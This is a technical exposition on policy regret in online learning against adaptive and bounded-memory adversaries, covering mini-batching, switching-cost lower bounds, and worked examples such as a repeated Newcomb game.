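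Even a slight response from the adversary can be enough to make policy regret linear. If the adversary in Arora and colleagues' proof imposed a loss of 0.01 per round instead of 1, the policy regret would be a hundred times smaller but still linear.

*On the Impossibility of Learning to Cooperate with Adaptive Partner Strategies* (Loftin and Oliehoek, 2022) shows that in some infinitely repeated games, no learning algorithm can reliably learn to cooperate with every adaptive partner. A learner that does not know what its partner responds to can therefore fail even when the partner is willing to cooperate.

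Limits on switching between actions lead to an impossibility of a different kind. Altschuler and Talwar (2018), in *Online learning over a finite action set with limited switching*, consider a learner that may change its action at most $S$ times. Their adversary is the one that charges 1 for repeating the previous action and 0 for changing it, with two actions and full-information feedback. The learner loses 1 in every round after the first in which it does not switch, so it loses at least $T-1-S$. On the learner's own history, exactly one of the two actions has a loss of 1 in each round after the first. The two actions' totals therefore add up to $T-1$, and the better of them is at most $(T-1)/2$. The regret is at least

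$$(T-1-S)-\frac{T-1}{2}=\frac{T-1}{2}-S.$$

With 1,000 rounds and 100 switches, that is 399.5. The same adversary works when switches are unlimited but each adds 1 or more to the learner's loss, because the learner then loses at least 1 per round whether it switches or not. Altschuler and Talwar conclude that adaptive adversaries are too powerful in these settings, and consider only oblivious ones in the rest of their paper.

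This result holds for external regret but not for policy regret. A player who actually repeated one action throughout would lose $T-1$ against this adversary, and no learner with a switching budget can lose more than that, so the learner's policy regret is zero or negative. If each switch is penalized, a learner that never switches also has zero policy regret.

Learning can also become very hard when the adversary is oblivious but the comparators have memory. In *Chasing Ghosts* (2014), Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz compare the learner with "stateful" policies, which choose each action based on an internal state that they update from the rewards they receive. In their example, a driver takes one of three routes to work each day and learns only how satisfying that route was, from 0 to 1. A useful rule is to take route 1 the day after a middling score between 1/3 and 2/3, route 2 after a very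 low or very high one, and route 3 otherwise. The driver doesn't know which route to start with, so there are three policies to compete with, one for each starting route.

With full information, the driver could calculate how each policy would have done and keep regret to order $\sqrt{T}$. With bandit feedback, a driver who leaves a policy's path no longer knows which route that policy would be on, and can only guess how to rejoin it. Feige and colleagues prove that no learner can guarantee regret of a lower order than $T/\log^{3/2}T$, even in the driver's example, and give an algorithm that achieves roughly $T/\log^{1/4}T$. The best guarantee is therefore barely sublinear. Even at the $T/\log^{3/2}T$ rate, a learner that had played a million rounds would have to reach a total of more than three billion to halve its average regret, compared with four million at the $\sqrt{T}$ rate.

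Feige and colleagues also considered an adversary with its own memory. They call sublinear regret "hopeless" in general against such an adversary, because the first action might determine all future rewards. Their algorithm still works, however, if the rewards depend only on a fixed number of recent actions.

### Limiting the size of the reaction

A different way out is to let the adversary remember everything but limit how strongly it reacts. Hu, Cai and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2026), in *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World*, do this for a full-information algorithm called COMPASS-Hedge, which mixes Hedge with a trusted baseline strategy. Let $m_t(a\mid h)$ be the expected loss of action $a$ in round $t$ after history $h$. Hu and colleagues assume that there are numbers $\varepsilon_t$ such that

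$$\left|m_t(a\mid h)-m_t(a\mid h')\right|\le\varepsilon_t$$

for every action and any two histories, and that over any $n$ consecutive rounds these numbers add up to at most a constant times $\sqrt{n}$. A small fixed limit per round would not be enough, as the version of the first-action adversary that charges 0.01 shows. The reactions have to become negligible on average. An adversary that punished a wrong first action by charging $1/\sqrt{t}$ in round $t$ would qualify, although it never forgets.

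Hu and colleagues introduce the assumption to get around Arora and colleagues' lower bound on policy regret, but their theorem bounds external regret, to which that lower bound does not apply. With $k$ actions, the bound is of order $\sqrt{T\log k}\,\log^2T$. The algorithm also keeps its regret against the trusted baseline to order $\log^2T$, again with the adversary's reactions held fixed.

With one more step, the assumption also bounds policy regret. In round $t$, replacing the learner's history with the comparator's own changes the comparator's expected loss by at most $\varepsilon_t$. Over the whole game, external regret and policy regret therefore differ by at most $\sum_t\varepsilon_t$, which is of order $\sqrt{T}$, so policy regret is also sublinear. In an appendix, Hu and colleagues relax the limit on the total reaction from order $\sqrt{n}$ to order $n^{\gamma}$, for any $\gamma$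 below 1. Their bound grows to order $(T^{\gamma}+\sqrt{T\log k})\log^2T$, and converting it to a bound on policy regret by the same step adds at most a term of order $T^{\gamma}$.

Hu and colleagues' assumption excludes most of the cases that make policy regret worth defining. An investor who pays a commission of 0.1 for each change of stock faces a reaction of 0.1 every day, so the total grows linearly with the number of days. The one-round predictor in the repeated Newcomb game moves a million dollars in response to a single choice, and can do so in every round. Under the assumption, a learner could ignore the adversary's reactions, minimise external regret and still have low policy regret. The standard remedy is instead to bound the adversary's memory, which allows reactions of any size as long as they depend only on the learner's recent choices.

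## How does a bound on the adversary's memory make learning possible?

If an adversary remembers only the last $m$ actions, a learner can find out the loss of always playing a given action by repeating it. After $m$ rounds, the adversary remembers no other action, so the loss from playing it again is the same as if the learner had played it from the start. Arora and colleagues use this fact to build mini-batching, a general method that turns an algorithm with low external regret into one with low policy regret.

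### Playing in blocks

The method runs an existing algorithm, such as EXP3, as the base learner inside a loop. It divides the $T$ rounds into consecutive blocks of $\tau$ rounds and treats each block as follows.

1. The base learner draws one action from its current probabilities.
2. The loop plays that action in all $\tau$ rounds of the block. Meanwhile the base learner gets no feedback and keeps its probabilities as they are.
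3. At the end of the block, the loop averages the $\tau$ losses and passes the average to the base learner as if it were the loss of a single round.
4. The base learner updates its probabilities once, and the next block begins.

The base learner therefore plays a game of only about $T/\tau$ rounds. Its guarantee is still for external regret, which in the original game evaluates the comparator $y$ one round at a time, each time with the learner's own history. Over blocks, external regret evaluates $y$ played for $\tau$ rounds in a row, and the adversary reacts to $y$ within the block. The actions before the block are still the learner's, but they stop affecting the losses after $m$ rounds. External regret over blocks is therefore close to policy regret over rounds, and the proof bounds the difference.

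### The proof

Suppose that the base learner's external regret over $J$ rounds is at most $R(J)$ against any adaptive adversary. Arora and colleagues prove that if $\tau>m$, the policy regret of the version that plays in blocks is at most

$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Let $J$ be the number of complete blocks and $L$ the learner's expected total loss in them. Let $Y$ be the total loss that a player who has chosen $y$ since round 1 would suffer in the same rounds. The base learner's guarantee uses a slightly different total, $Y'$, in which each block's loss is computed as if the learner played $y$ throughout that block, but the adversary remembers the learner's actual choices in earlier blocks.

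In the first $m$ rounds of a block, the adversary may still remember part of the previous block, so the losses in $Y'$ and $Y$ can differ. Each loss lies between 0 and 1, so these rounds contribute at most $m$ to the difference. From round $m+1$ onwards, the current action and the $m$ before it are all $y$, so the losses are identical. Over all $J$ blocks, $Y'$ therefore exceeds $Y$ by at most $Jm$.

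The base learner's losses are averages over $\tau$ rounds, so multiplying its guarantee by $\tau$ gives $L-Y'\le\tau R(J)$ for total losses. Adding the two inequalities gives $L-Y\le\tau R(J)+Jm$. There are at most $T/\tau$ complete blocks, and in the fewer than $\tau$ rounds left over, the learner loses at most $\tau$ more than $y$ does.

In the bound, the term $\tau R(T/\tau)$ comes from the base learner's own mistakes, since a badly chosen action is now played for $\tau$ rounds. The term $Tm/\tau$ accounts for the misleading rounds at the start of each block, and the final $\tau$ accounts for the incomplete block.

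Longer blocks reduce the number of misleading rounds but slow down learning. If $R(J)=CJ^q$ for some exponent $q$ between 0 and 1, the bound becomes

$$C\,T^q\tau^{1-q}+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+\tau.$$

Arora and colleagues choose $\tau=C^{-1/(2-q)}\,T^{(1-q)/(2-q)}$. The first term then equals $(CT)^{1/(2-q)}$ and the second is $m$ times as large, so the policy regret is at most about $(m+1)(CT)^{1/(2-q)}$. The remaining term, $\tau$, grows more slowly and hardly matters in a long game. When $q<1$, the exponent $1/(2-q)$ is also below 1, so sublinear external regret becomes sublinear policy regret. But the exponent is larger than $q$, so the conversion worsens the guaranteed rate.

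### What the bound is worth for EXP3

For EXP3, $q=1/2$ and $C=\sqrt{7k\log k}$, which gives policy regret of order $T^{2/3}$. With two actions, a million rounds and an adversary that remembers one round, $C$ is about 3.12 and the recommended block has about 47 rounds. Learning then adds at most about 21,400 to the policy regret, the misleading rounds add about 21,300, and the incomplete block adds at most 47. The total is at most about 42,700, or 0.043 a round.

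By comparison, the bound on EXP3's external regret over the same million rounds is about 3,100, or 0.003 a round. The gap between the two bounds widens with time, because halving the average policy regret at the $T^{2/3}$ rate takes eight times as many rounds, compared with four times as many for the average external regret.

The bound also rises quickly with $m$. The filling station owner who looks back over seven days of prices has $m=7$. With blocks of 47 rounds, the misleading rounds alone account for up to about 149,000 of the regret, and the whole bound is about 170,000, or 0.17 a round.

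### The predictor that remembers one round

In the repeated Newcomb game, the predictor fills the second box if the player one-boxed in the previous round. Two-boxing therefore pays \$1,000 more than one-boxing in any single round, and EXP3 drifts towards it. Suppose EXP3 now plays the same game for a million rounds in blocks of 47. The average payoffs per round that it receives as feedback, in dollars, are:

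| | Previous block one-boxed | Previous block two-boxed |
|---|---|---|
| One-box for 47 rounds | 1,000,000 | 978,723 |
| Two-box for 47 rounds | 22,277 | 1,000 |

One-boxing now earns about \$977,700 more per round on average, whichever choice the player made in the previous block. A player who switches to one-boxing finds the box empty in the first round and full in the other 46. A player who switches to two-boxing collects the million once and then \$1,000 a round. Nearly all the millions that one-boxing produces now arrive within the same block, so EXP3 credits them to one-boxing instead of to whatever it plays next.

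Even blocks of two rounds are long enough to reverse the preference, because one-boxing then pays \$499,000 more per round than two-boxing.

EXP3's guarantee now limits two-boxing to an expected total of about 465 of the 21,276 complete blocks, or 2.2 per cent. The learner therefore earns at least about \$978 billion on average, compared with \$1,000 billion for constant one-boxing and about \$1 billion for constant two-boxing. The general formula allows roughly twice this much policy regret because it counts a loss from misleading rounds in every block, while in this game those rounds matter only when the learner changes its action.

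In exchange, the learner gives up low external regret over individual rounds. It one-boxes in at least about 98 per cent of rounds, and each of those adds \$1,000 to its external regret. The total is close to \$1 billion and grows in proportion to $T$.

Arora and colleagues left open in 2012 whether mini-batching was necessary, and suggested that unmodified EXP3 might have a useful bound on its policy regret. No sublinear bound can hold for it against every adversary with a memory of one round, because EXP3 guarantees sublinear external regret, and in the repeated Newcomb game policy regret and external regret can't both be sublinear. Getting such a bound therefore requires changing EXP3, though not necessarily by mini-batching.

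### Other kinds of actions

The proof does not require $k$ separate actions, so the method also works when the learner chooses from a continuous range or a very large set. Arora and colleagues apply it to three such problems.

In bandit convex optimisation, an action is a point in a bounded region with $d$ dimensions, such as a set of $d$ prices, and the loss is a convex function of the current point. Bandit linear optimisation is the special case with a linear loss. In bandit submodular minimisation, an action is a subset of $k$ items, and adding an item to a set never raises the loss by more than adding it to any subset of that set, as with the cost of goods sold at a bulk discount. There are $2^k$ subsets, so 20 items give more than a million actions, and EXP3 would have to try them one by one. The specialised algorithm's regret bound grows with $k$ instead of $2^k$.

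| Problem | Base learner's external regret | Policy regret with blocks | Rounds needed to halve average policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| $k$ separate actions | $T^{1/2}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | 8 times as many |
| Convex losses | $T^{3/4}$ | $T^{4/5}$ | 32 times as many |
| Linear losses | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | 16 times as many |
| Submodular losses | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{3/4}$ | 16 times as many |

The table leaves out constants, which can be large. The bound for convex losses is $(m+1)\big(18d(\sqrt{LD}+1)T\big)^{4/5}$ plus lower-order terms, where $D$ is the diameter of the region and $L$ limits how steeply the loss can change. Even with $d=L=D=m=1$, the bound stays above $T$ until the game has lasted about 54 million rounds. It is uninformative before then, because no learner can lose more than $T$.

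For a learner that knows $m$, Arora and colleagues improve the rate for linear losses to $T^{2/3}$, up to a logarithmic factor. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that no learner can beat the rate for $k$ separate actions by more than logarithmic factors if the range of losses may drift over time. For convex and submodular losses, any base learner with a better external regret bound also gives a better policy regret bound. For instance, external regret of order $\sqrt T$ against adaptive adversaries would bring either rate down to $T^{2/3}$.

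### What it helps to know about the memory

The learner can run mini-batching without knowing $m$, as long as the blocks turn out to be longer than the adversary's memory. A learner that knows $m$ can improve it in two ways.

It can choose a better block length. The recommended $\tau$ ignores $m$, but the value that minimises the first two terms of the bound is

$$\tau=\left(\frac{m}{(1-q)\,C}\right)^{1/(2-q)}T^{(1-q)/(2-q)}.$$

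Choosing the block length according to $m$ makes little difference for EXP3 when $m=1$. Blocks of about 74 rounds instead of 47 lower the bound from 42,700 to about 40,400. When $m=7$, the best block length is about 272 rounds, and the bound falls from 170,000 to about 77,400. In general, this choice makes the bound for EXP3 grow like $m^{1/3}$ instead of $m+1$.

The learner can also exclude the first $m$ rounds of each block from the average it passes to the base learner. It still incurs the losses in those rounds, but they no longer distort the feedback. In the Newcomb game, one-boxing then averages exactly \$1,000,000 and two-boxing exactly \$1,000 whatever the previous block was, so the two columns of block averages become identical.

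This step makes each block's average depend only on the current block, rather than also on the one before it, so the base learner faces an oblivious adversary instead of one with a memory of 1. The learner can therefore use base algorithms whose guarantees hold only against oblivious adversaries. Arora and colleagues obtain their better rate for linear losses this way, using an algorithm by Abernethy, Hazan and Rakhlin whose external regret is guaranteed to be of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ only against oblivious adversaries.

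### Comparators that change their action

So far the comparators have been constant actions, which are a poor standard if the adversary's behaviour changes during the game. Suppose a new predictor takes over halfway through the million rounds of the Newcomb game, and fills the box after two-boxing but leaves it empty after one-boxing. Constant one-boxing would earn \$500 billion and constant two-boxing about \$501 billion. A player who one-boxed in the first half and two-boxed in the second would earn about \$1,000 billion. A learner could have no policy regret against constant actions and still earn only about half of what was available.

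Arora and colleagues extend their theorem to comparators that change action at most $s$ times, provided that the base learner has low external regret against such comparators too. Their proof handles each block separately, and $s$ changes can fall in at most $s$ blocks. In the worst case the learner loses 1 more than the comparator in every round of those blocks, which adds $s\tau$ to the bound:

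$$\tau R\!\left(\frac{T}{\tau}\right)+\frac{Tm}{\tau}+(s+1)\tau.$$

A variant of EXP3 called EXP3.S meets the condition. When run in blocks, its policy regret is at most $(m+1)(7ks\log(kT))^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, plus a term of order $T^{1/3}$. With $k=2$ actions, $m=1$, $T=10^6$ rounds and $s=1$ change of action, the bound is about 118,000, or 0.12 a round. The learner doesn't need to know when the change will happen, but the number of changes must stay fixed as the game gets longer.

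The theorem also covers comparators that modify the learner's own play. Such a comparator applies a replacement rule $\phi$ to every action the learner took. Internal regret uses rules that replace one particular action with another and leave the rest alone, while swap regret allows every action to have its own replacement. A filling station with three possible prices has 27 such rules, one of which charges the middle price wherever the station charged the low one and otherwise changes nothing. The ordinary version of swap regret changes only the current action. The policy version has the adversary react to the whole altered sequence:

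$$\max_{\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Big(f_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)-f_t(\phi(X_1),\dots,\phi(X_t))\Big)\right].$$

Arora and colleagues state that the original bound still holds if $R$ bounds the base learner's ordinary regret against the same rules. They omit the proof, but the earlier argument still works. A learner that repeats one action throughout a block also repeats its replacement throughout the altered block, so after the first $m$ rounds of the block the adversary remembers only the replacement. Blum and Mansour had already shown how to convert an algorithm with low external regret into one with low internal regret. Running the converted algorithm over blocks gives low internal policy regret.

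### Earlier versions of the idea

Merhav, Ordentlich and colleagues (2002), in *On Sequential Strategies for Loss Functions with Memory*, already proved a $T^{2/3}$ guarantee for learners with full-information feedback, motivated by actions with long-term effects and by switching costs. Their learner's average excess loss over the best of a finite set of strategies shrinks like $T^{-1/3}$, compared with $T^{-1/2}$ when losses have no memory. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe the technique as taking an algorithm for oblivious adversaries and preventing it from switching often.

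In their earlier work, Merhav and colleagues go further than the theorem for constant actions by also competing with randomised finite-state strategies, which choose actions using a limited internal memory. This multiplies the regret bound by a small logarithmic factor. Arora and colleagues add an extension to bandit feedback at the same rate, a shorter proof, and a method that works with many base learners instead of one particular algorithm. For losses with memory that satisfy certain conditions, *Online Learning for Loss Functions with Memory and Applications to Statistical Arbitrage* (2013) later improved on $T^{2/3}$ with an algorithm whose regret is of order $\sqrt T$.

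De Farias and Megiddo also had their learner stay with a choice for several rounds, but they made the stays longer over time. In phase $i$, their Strategic Experts Algorithm picks an expert at random with probability $1/i$, and otherwise picks the one with the highest average payoff so far. It follows an expert for one round the first time that expert is chosen, two rounds the second time, and so on. An expert's average includes only what the learner earned while following it, so the algorithm never has to estimate what an expert would have earned against the opponent's recorded moves. The phases eventually become longer than any fixed memory, and the learner doesn't need to know $m$ or $T$.

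De Farias and Megiddo assume that the opponent is "flexible", meaning that each expert has a long-run average payoff $\mu$ that the learner approaches by following the expert for long enough, whatever happened before. If the learner follows the expert for $n$ rounds, its average payoff over those rounds must differ from $\mu$ in expectation by at most a constant times $n^{-b}$, for some $b>1/4$. Under this assumption, their algorithm's long-run average payoff is at least that of the best expert, with probability 1. Tit-for-Tat satisfies the assumption for experts that always cooperate or always defect, and the algorithm learns to cooperate with it.

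Flexibility and bounded memory cover different opponents. De Farias and Megiddo's examples include an opponent who responds to how often the player has chosen each action, with less weight on older choices. If the weight falls by a tenth each round, a choice made 47 rounds ago counts for less than 1 per cent of the latest one, but its weight never reaches zero. This opponent is therefore not $m$-memory-bounded for any $m$, although the experts algorithm may still learn to play against it. An oblivious stock market has no memory, but it can violate flexibility if the average return on a stock never converges. Mini-batching works there because it compares the learner with each action over the rounds that actually occurred and does not require stable losses. Arora and colleagues also give a rate for games of finite length, while the theorem on flexible opponents concerns only the limit.

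Maillard and Munos (2011), in *Adaptive Bandits*, instead group histories into classes and assume that the rewards the adversary assigns depend only on the class and the current action. If the adversary remembers the last $m$ actions, each possible sequence of those actions is a class. The learner runs a separate copy of EXP3 for each class, and its regret is of order $\sqrt{TCk\log k}$, where $C$ is the number of classes.

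This rate is better than $T^{2/3}$, but there are $k^m$ classes. With two actions, there are 128 classes when $m=7$, which is manageable, but over a million when $m=20$.

A bigger problem is that Maillard and Munos still measure regret on the history the learner actually produced. In the repeated Newcomb game, the classes are "one-boxed last time" and "two-boxed last time". Two-boxing pays \$1,000 more in both, so each copy of EXP3 learns to two-box. The learner gets low regret by this measure but only about \$1,000 a round. Its classes capture exactly what the predictor remembers, but it never accounts for how its current choice determines the next class.

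The same issue affects an example in Maillard and Munos's paper, in which the opponent gives the player a reward of 1 for changing action and 0 for repeating it. They say that a constant action earns $T/2$ in this game. That is right if the opponent is reacting to a player who alternates, but a player who actually repeated one action would earn 1 in the first round and nothing afterwards.

### Where the guarantee runs out

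That game also shows how much mini-batching's guarantee depends on the comparators. Over a million rounds, a player who tosses a coin each round earns about 500,000, while a learner with blocks of 47 rounds can earn at most 1 per block, or 21,277 in total. The guarantee still holds for this learner because every constant action earns only 1 over the whole game, so its policy regret is zero or negative.

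Maillard and Munos had in mind a real problem of this kind, the treatment of HIV. The virus mutates and becomes resistant to any single drug, so a good treatment has to alternate between drugs. Allowing the comparators a fixed number of changes does not help, because the best sequence keeps changing action for as long as the game lasts. *Complete Policy Regret Bounds for Tallying Bandits* (2022) considers the opposite extreme, in which the learner competes with every possible sequence of actions. In some games no learner can do this efficiently, even if the adversary has a bounded memory and its losses are further restricted.

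The guarantee also weakens as the adversary's memory $m$ grows. With two actions, a million rounds and blocks of 47 rounds, the bound is below 0.1 per round only for $m\le 3$, and it exceeds $T$ once $m$ reaches 46.

If the memory is longer than the block, the learner can learn the wrong action. Suppose the predictor fills the box according to what the learner did exactly 100 rounds earlier. With blocks of 47 rounds, the learner's choices in a block don't affect the box until after that block has ended, so every block average favours two-boxing by \$1,000 and EXP3 learns to two-box. The recommended block length grows like $T^{1/3}$ and would eventually be long enough, but it reaches 101 rounds only in games of about ten million rounds. A learner that knew $m$ could use longer blocks from the start.

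Longer blocks do not help against the opponent in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who never cooperates again after a single defection. EXP3 starts with equal probabilities, so it has a 50% chance of defecting throughout its first block. If it does, the opponent keeps defecting however long EXP3 later cooperates, and the block averages favor defection for the rest of the game.

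## How slowly can policy regret be made to grow, and what structure helps?

Mini-batching keeps policy regret to order $T^{2/3}$ against any adversary with a fixed memory, while external regret need only grow like $\sqrt T$. For a learner with $k$ separate actions, a cleverer method usually can't reduce policy regret to order $\sqrt T$, because some adversary with a short memory forces about $T^{2/3}$ on every learner. To reach $\sqrt T$, the learner needs either losses with helpful structure or more information than the usual kinds of feedback provide.

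Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues tabulated the best possible rates in 2013, and the table below adds later results. Apart from logarithmic factors, some learner guarantees each rate and no learner can beat it.

| | Oblivious | Oblivious, with switching costs | Memory of 1 | Memory of 2 or more | Unlimited memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full information | $\sqrt T$ | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T$ |
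| Bandit feedback | $\sqrt T$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T^{2/3}$ | $T$ |

The 2013 table left one entry open. For a memory of 1 with full information, the best rate was known only to lie between $\sqrt T$ and $T^{2/3}$. Feng and Loh (2018) proved in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* that it is $T^{2/3}$.

Switching costs are the mildest kind of reaction in the table. The losses themselves are oblivious, but the learner incurs an extra loss of 1 whenever it changes its action. This is also the only column in which the type of feedback changes the rate. No algorithm can keep the total regret, including switching costs, to order $\sqrt T$ with bandit feedback, but Kalai and Vempala's Follow the Lazy Leader algorithm does so with full information. It keeps both the regret before switching costs and the expected number of switches to order $\sqrt T$.

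### Why switching costs are worse under bandit feedback

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove the bandit result with two actions whose losses rise and fall together. The loss of action 1 follows a random walk, which means that it changes in each round by a fresh random amount $\xi_s$ with a typical size of 1. The loss of action 2 is always the same number plus or minus $T^{-1/3}$:

$$L_t(1)=\sum_{s=1}^{t}\xi_s,\qquad L_t(2)=L_t(1)+Z\,T^{-1/3}.$$

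The adversary tosses a coin before the game to set $Z$ to $1$ or $-1$. In a game of a million rounds, one action is then better than the other by 0.01 in every round.

A learner that stays with one action sees only the random steps, which look the same whichever action is better. If it switches, the change in its loss is a random step plus or minus 0.01. Each switch therefore measures the 0.01 gap once, with an error of about 1. The average of $n$ measurements has an error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so the learner needs about 10,000 switches to find the better action, and each switch carries a penalty of 1. If it switches much less often, it can do little better than guess, and it loses 0.01 in about half of the million rounds, or 5,000 in total. Its regret is of order $T^{2/3}$ either way. The theorem guarantees regret of at least $T^{2/3}/40$, which is 250 here.

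The adversary chooses this gap because it is the worst one for the learner. If the gap is $\varepsilon$, finding the better action takes about $1/\varepsilon^2$ switches, while ignoring the difference adds at most $\varepsilon T$ to the regret. A gap of 0.1 takes about 100 switches to detect, and ignoring a gap of 0.001 over a million rounds adds at most 1,000 to the regret. These two quantities are equal when $\varepsilon=T^{-1/3}$. With full information, the learner would see both losses in the first round and know which action was better.

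### Keeping the losses between 0 and 1

The losses in this construction follow an ordinary random walk, so after a million rounds they are typically about 1,000 in size, while the standard model keeps them between 0 and 1. It was therefore unclear whether the $T^{2/3}$ rate was only a side effect of letting the losses drift outside that range.

Making the steps a thousand times smaller would keep the losses in range, but a gap of 0.01 would then be obvious after a single switch. The adversary would have to shrink the gap too, and balancing the two costs again gives a regret of about $T^{1/3}$, less than the $\sqrt T$ that an adversary can force without switching costs.

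Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, solved this with a multi-scale random walk. In an ordinary walk, the loss in round $t$ is the loss in round $t-1$ plus a random step. In theirs, the random step is added to the loss in some earlier round $\rho(t)$. Writing $t$ in binary and changing the last 1 to a 0 gives $\rho(t)$. Round 180, for example, is 10110100 in binary, so its loss builds on that of round 176, which builds on round 160, then round 128, then the starting value. The loss in round 180 is therefore the starting value plus four random steps, compared with 180 steps in an ordinary walk.

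In a game of a million rounds, each loss contains at most 20 steps. The adversary can therefore use steps with a typical size of about 0.006, which is large enough to hide the gap. With probability at least 5/6, every loss stays between 0 and 1. The adversary clips any loss that falls outside that range.

The learner gets useful information only by comparing rounds $t$ and $\rho(t)$ when it played different actions in them, which requires a switch between the two. In an ordinary random walk, each switch falls between only one such pair. In the multi-scale walk, it can fall between up to 20 pairs, which helps the learner a little. If the losses in each round were independent, a single switch could help with every later round.

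| How the losses are linked | Random steps in one loss, at most | Useful comparisons per switch, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Independent in each round | $1$ | $T$ |
| Ordinary random walk | $T$ | $1$ |
| Multi-scale random walk | about $\log_2 T$ | about $\log_2 T$ |

Dekel and colleagues conclude that an adversary can force any learner to incur regret of at least $k^{1/3}T^{2/3}/(100\log_2 T)$. Mini-batched EXP3 matches this up to logarithmic factors, but the constants are far apart. With two actions and a million rounds, the lower bound is about 6, while the mini-batching guarantee calculated earlier is about 42,700. The theorems therefore establish how policy regret grows but only loosely bound its size in a game of that length.

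The factor $k^{1/3}$ comes from the same trade-off, except that the learner now has to test $k$ actions, which takes about $k/\varepsilon^2$ switches. If each switch costs $c$ instead of 1, the bound becomes $c^{1/3}k^{1/3}T^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors. Cutting a commission to a tenth therefore reduces the regret only by about half.

Dekel and colleagues also show that if a bandit algorithm's regret before switching costs is at most about $T^{\alpha}$, some sequences of losses force it to switch actions about $T^{2(1-\alpha)}$ times. For EXP3, $\alpha$ is 1/2, so it may have to switch in nearly a constant share of rounds, and an investor who used it while paying commission could have almost linear regret. Mini-batching has higher regret before switching costs, with $\alpha=2/3$, but it switches at most about $T^{2/3}$ times.

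### Full information about the wrong past

With full-information feedback, the adversary can make the game as hard as the bandit version by charging the learner one round late. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues start with the random-walk losses $\ell_t$ and define

$$f_t(x_1,\dots,x_t)=\ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1})+\mathbb 1[x_{t-1}\neq x_{t-2}],$$

where the last term is 1 if the learner switched in the previous round and 0 otherwise. The current action $x_t$ doesn't appear on the right-hand side. Both actions therefore have the same loss in each round, and seeing both tells the learner nothing that it wouldn't learn from its own. It receives the same information as in the bandit game, a round later, so its regret is again at least of order $T^{2/3}$.

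This adversary needs a memory of 2, because it has to know whether the learner switched in the previous round. Feng and Loh reduce this to 1 by charging for a switch immediately:

$$f_t(x_{t-1},x_t)=\ell_{t-1}(x_{t-1})+\mathbb 1[x_t\neq x_{t-1}].$$

The losses of the two current actions now always differ by the switching charge, which the learner already knew. With the bounded losses of Dekel and colleagues, the learner's regret is therefore at least $T^{2/3}/(500\log_2 T)$ in a game of $T+1$ rounds.

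These examples also show that switching rarely, as mini-batching does, is not enough by itself to deal with an adversary that has a short memory. Under full information, Follow the Lazy Leader switches only about $\sqrt T$ times, but in the delayed game a learner that switches so rarely can't find out which action is better. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues conclude that controlling the number of switches is easier than dealing with a general bounded-memory adversary.

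The learner is missing information about what would have happened after a different past. Anava, Hazan and Mannor, in *Online Learning for Adversaries with Memory*, assume that it gets this information. After each round, their learner finds out what it would have lost with any sequence of recent actions. It can therefore calculate

$$g_t(x)=f_t(x,\dots,x),$$

the loss of someone who had been playing $x$ all along, and run an algorithm that switches rarely on these losses. Its real losses can differ from $g_t$ only in the $m$ rounds after a switch. If it switches about $\sqrt T$ times, this adds at most about $m\sqrt T$ to its regret, and the total stays of order $\sqrt T$.

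Anava and colleagues credit earlier work with this rate for separate actions. The rate doesn't contradict the $T^{2/3}$ in the table, because full information there shows only how other current actions would have done after the learner's actual past. The stronger feedback also covers other pasts, so a player who always two-boxes in the repeated Newcomb game would learn after round 2 that one-boxing in both rounds would have paid \$1,000,000 in the second.

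Feng and Loh also study feedback that falls between the two standard types, in which playing an action reveals the losses of certain other actions. If the learner can observe each action's loss either by playing that action or by playing any other, mini-batching still guarantees policy regret of about $T^{2/3}$ against an adversary with a fixed memory. Their guarantee is about $T^{3/4}$ in games with less informative feedback, where the learner can still observe every action's loss but may have to play particular other actions to do so. They leave open whether any game requires a rate that high.

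### Losses drawn afresh each round

The lower bound for switching costs depends on losses that are linked over time. If each round's losses are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, a learner can estimate how good an action is by repeating it, so it needs very few switches, even with bandit feedback.

Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues give an algorithm that divides a game of $T$ rounds into stages, with stage $s$ lasting $T^{1-2^{-s}}$ rounds. In a game of a million rounds, the first four stages last about 1,000, 31,600, 177,800 and 421,700 rounds, and the fifth takes the rest. In each stage, the learner splits the rounds equally among the remaining actions and can play each action in a single unbroken run. It then drops any action whose average loss is clearly worse than the best action's. With two actions, it switches at most ten times in the whole game.

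The stage lengths are chosen so that each stage adds a similar amount to the regret. The first lasts $\sqrt T$ rounds, so it adds at most about $\sqrt T$. By the end of the second, the learner has estimated each remaining action from roughly 31,600 rounds, or half that many if both remain. Any action that survives is therefore worse than the best by only about 0.0056 per round, ignoring constants. Playing it for all of the third stage adds about $0.0056\times 177{,}800$, or 1,000, which is again $\sqrt T$. Each later stage also adds about $\sqrt T$.

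Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bound the total regret at order $\sqrt{T\log\log\log T}$ for distributions in which extreme losses are rare. But their sum has one term of order $\sqrt T$ for each stage, so the bound should also be multiplied by the number of stages. This extra factor is small, since it grows like $\log\log T$ and is only five after a million rounds.

### Convex losses and small steps

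If the learner chooses a point in a continuous region, such as a price, it can change its choice gradually. An adversary that remembers only the last few choices then reacts almost as if the learner had been making its current choice all along. Anava and colleagues use this to get policy regret of order $\sqrt T$ without playing in blocks.

Suppose $g_t(x)$, the loss from playing $x$ all along, is convex. The learner can use gradient descent, which moves its point downhill on $g_t$ after each round by the slope times a step size $\eta$. If the slope is never more than $G$, the point moves by at most $\eta G$ in a round, so the point from $i$ rounds ago is at most $i\eta G$ from the current one.

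Now suppose that moving any one of the remembered points by a distance $d$ changes the loss by at most $Ld$. The learner's real loss then differs from $g_t(x_t)$ by at most

$$L\eta G(1+2+\dots+m)=\frac{\eta LG\,m(m+1)}{2}.$$

The usual analysis of gradient descent bounds its regret on the losses $g_t$ by $D^2/(2\eta)+\eta G^2T/2$, where $D$ is the diameter of the region. Adding the two parts over $T$ rounds gives

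$$\frac{D^2}{2\eta}+\frac{\eta T}{2}\Big(G^2+LG\,m(m+1)\Big).$$

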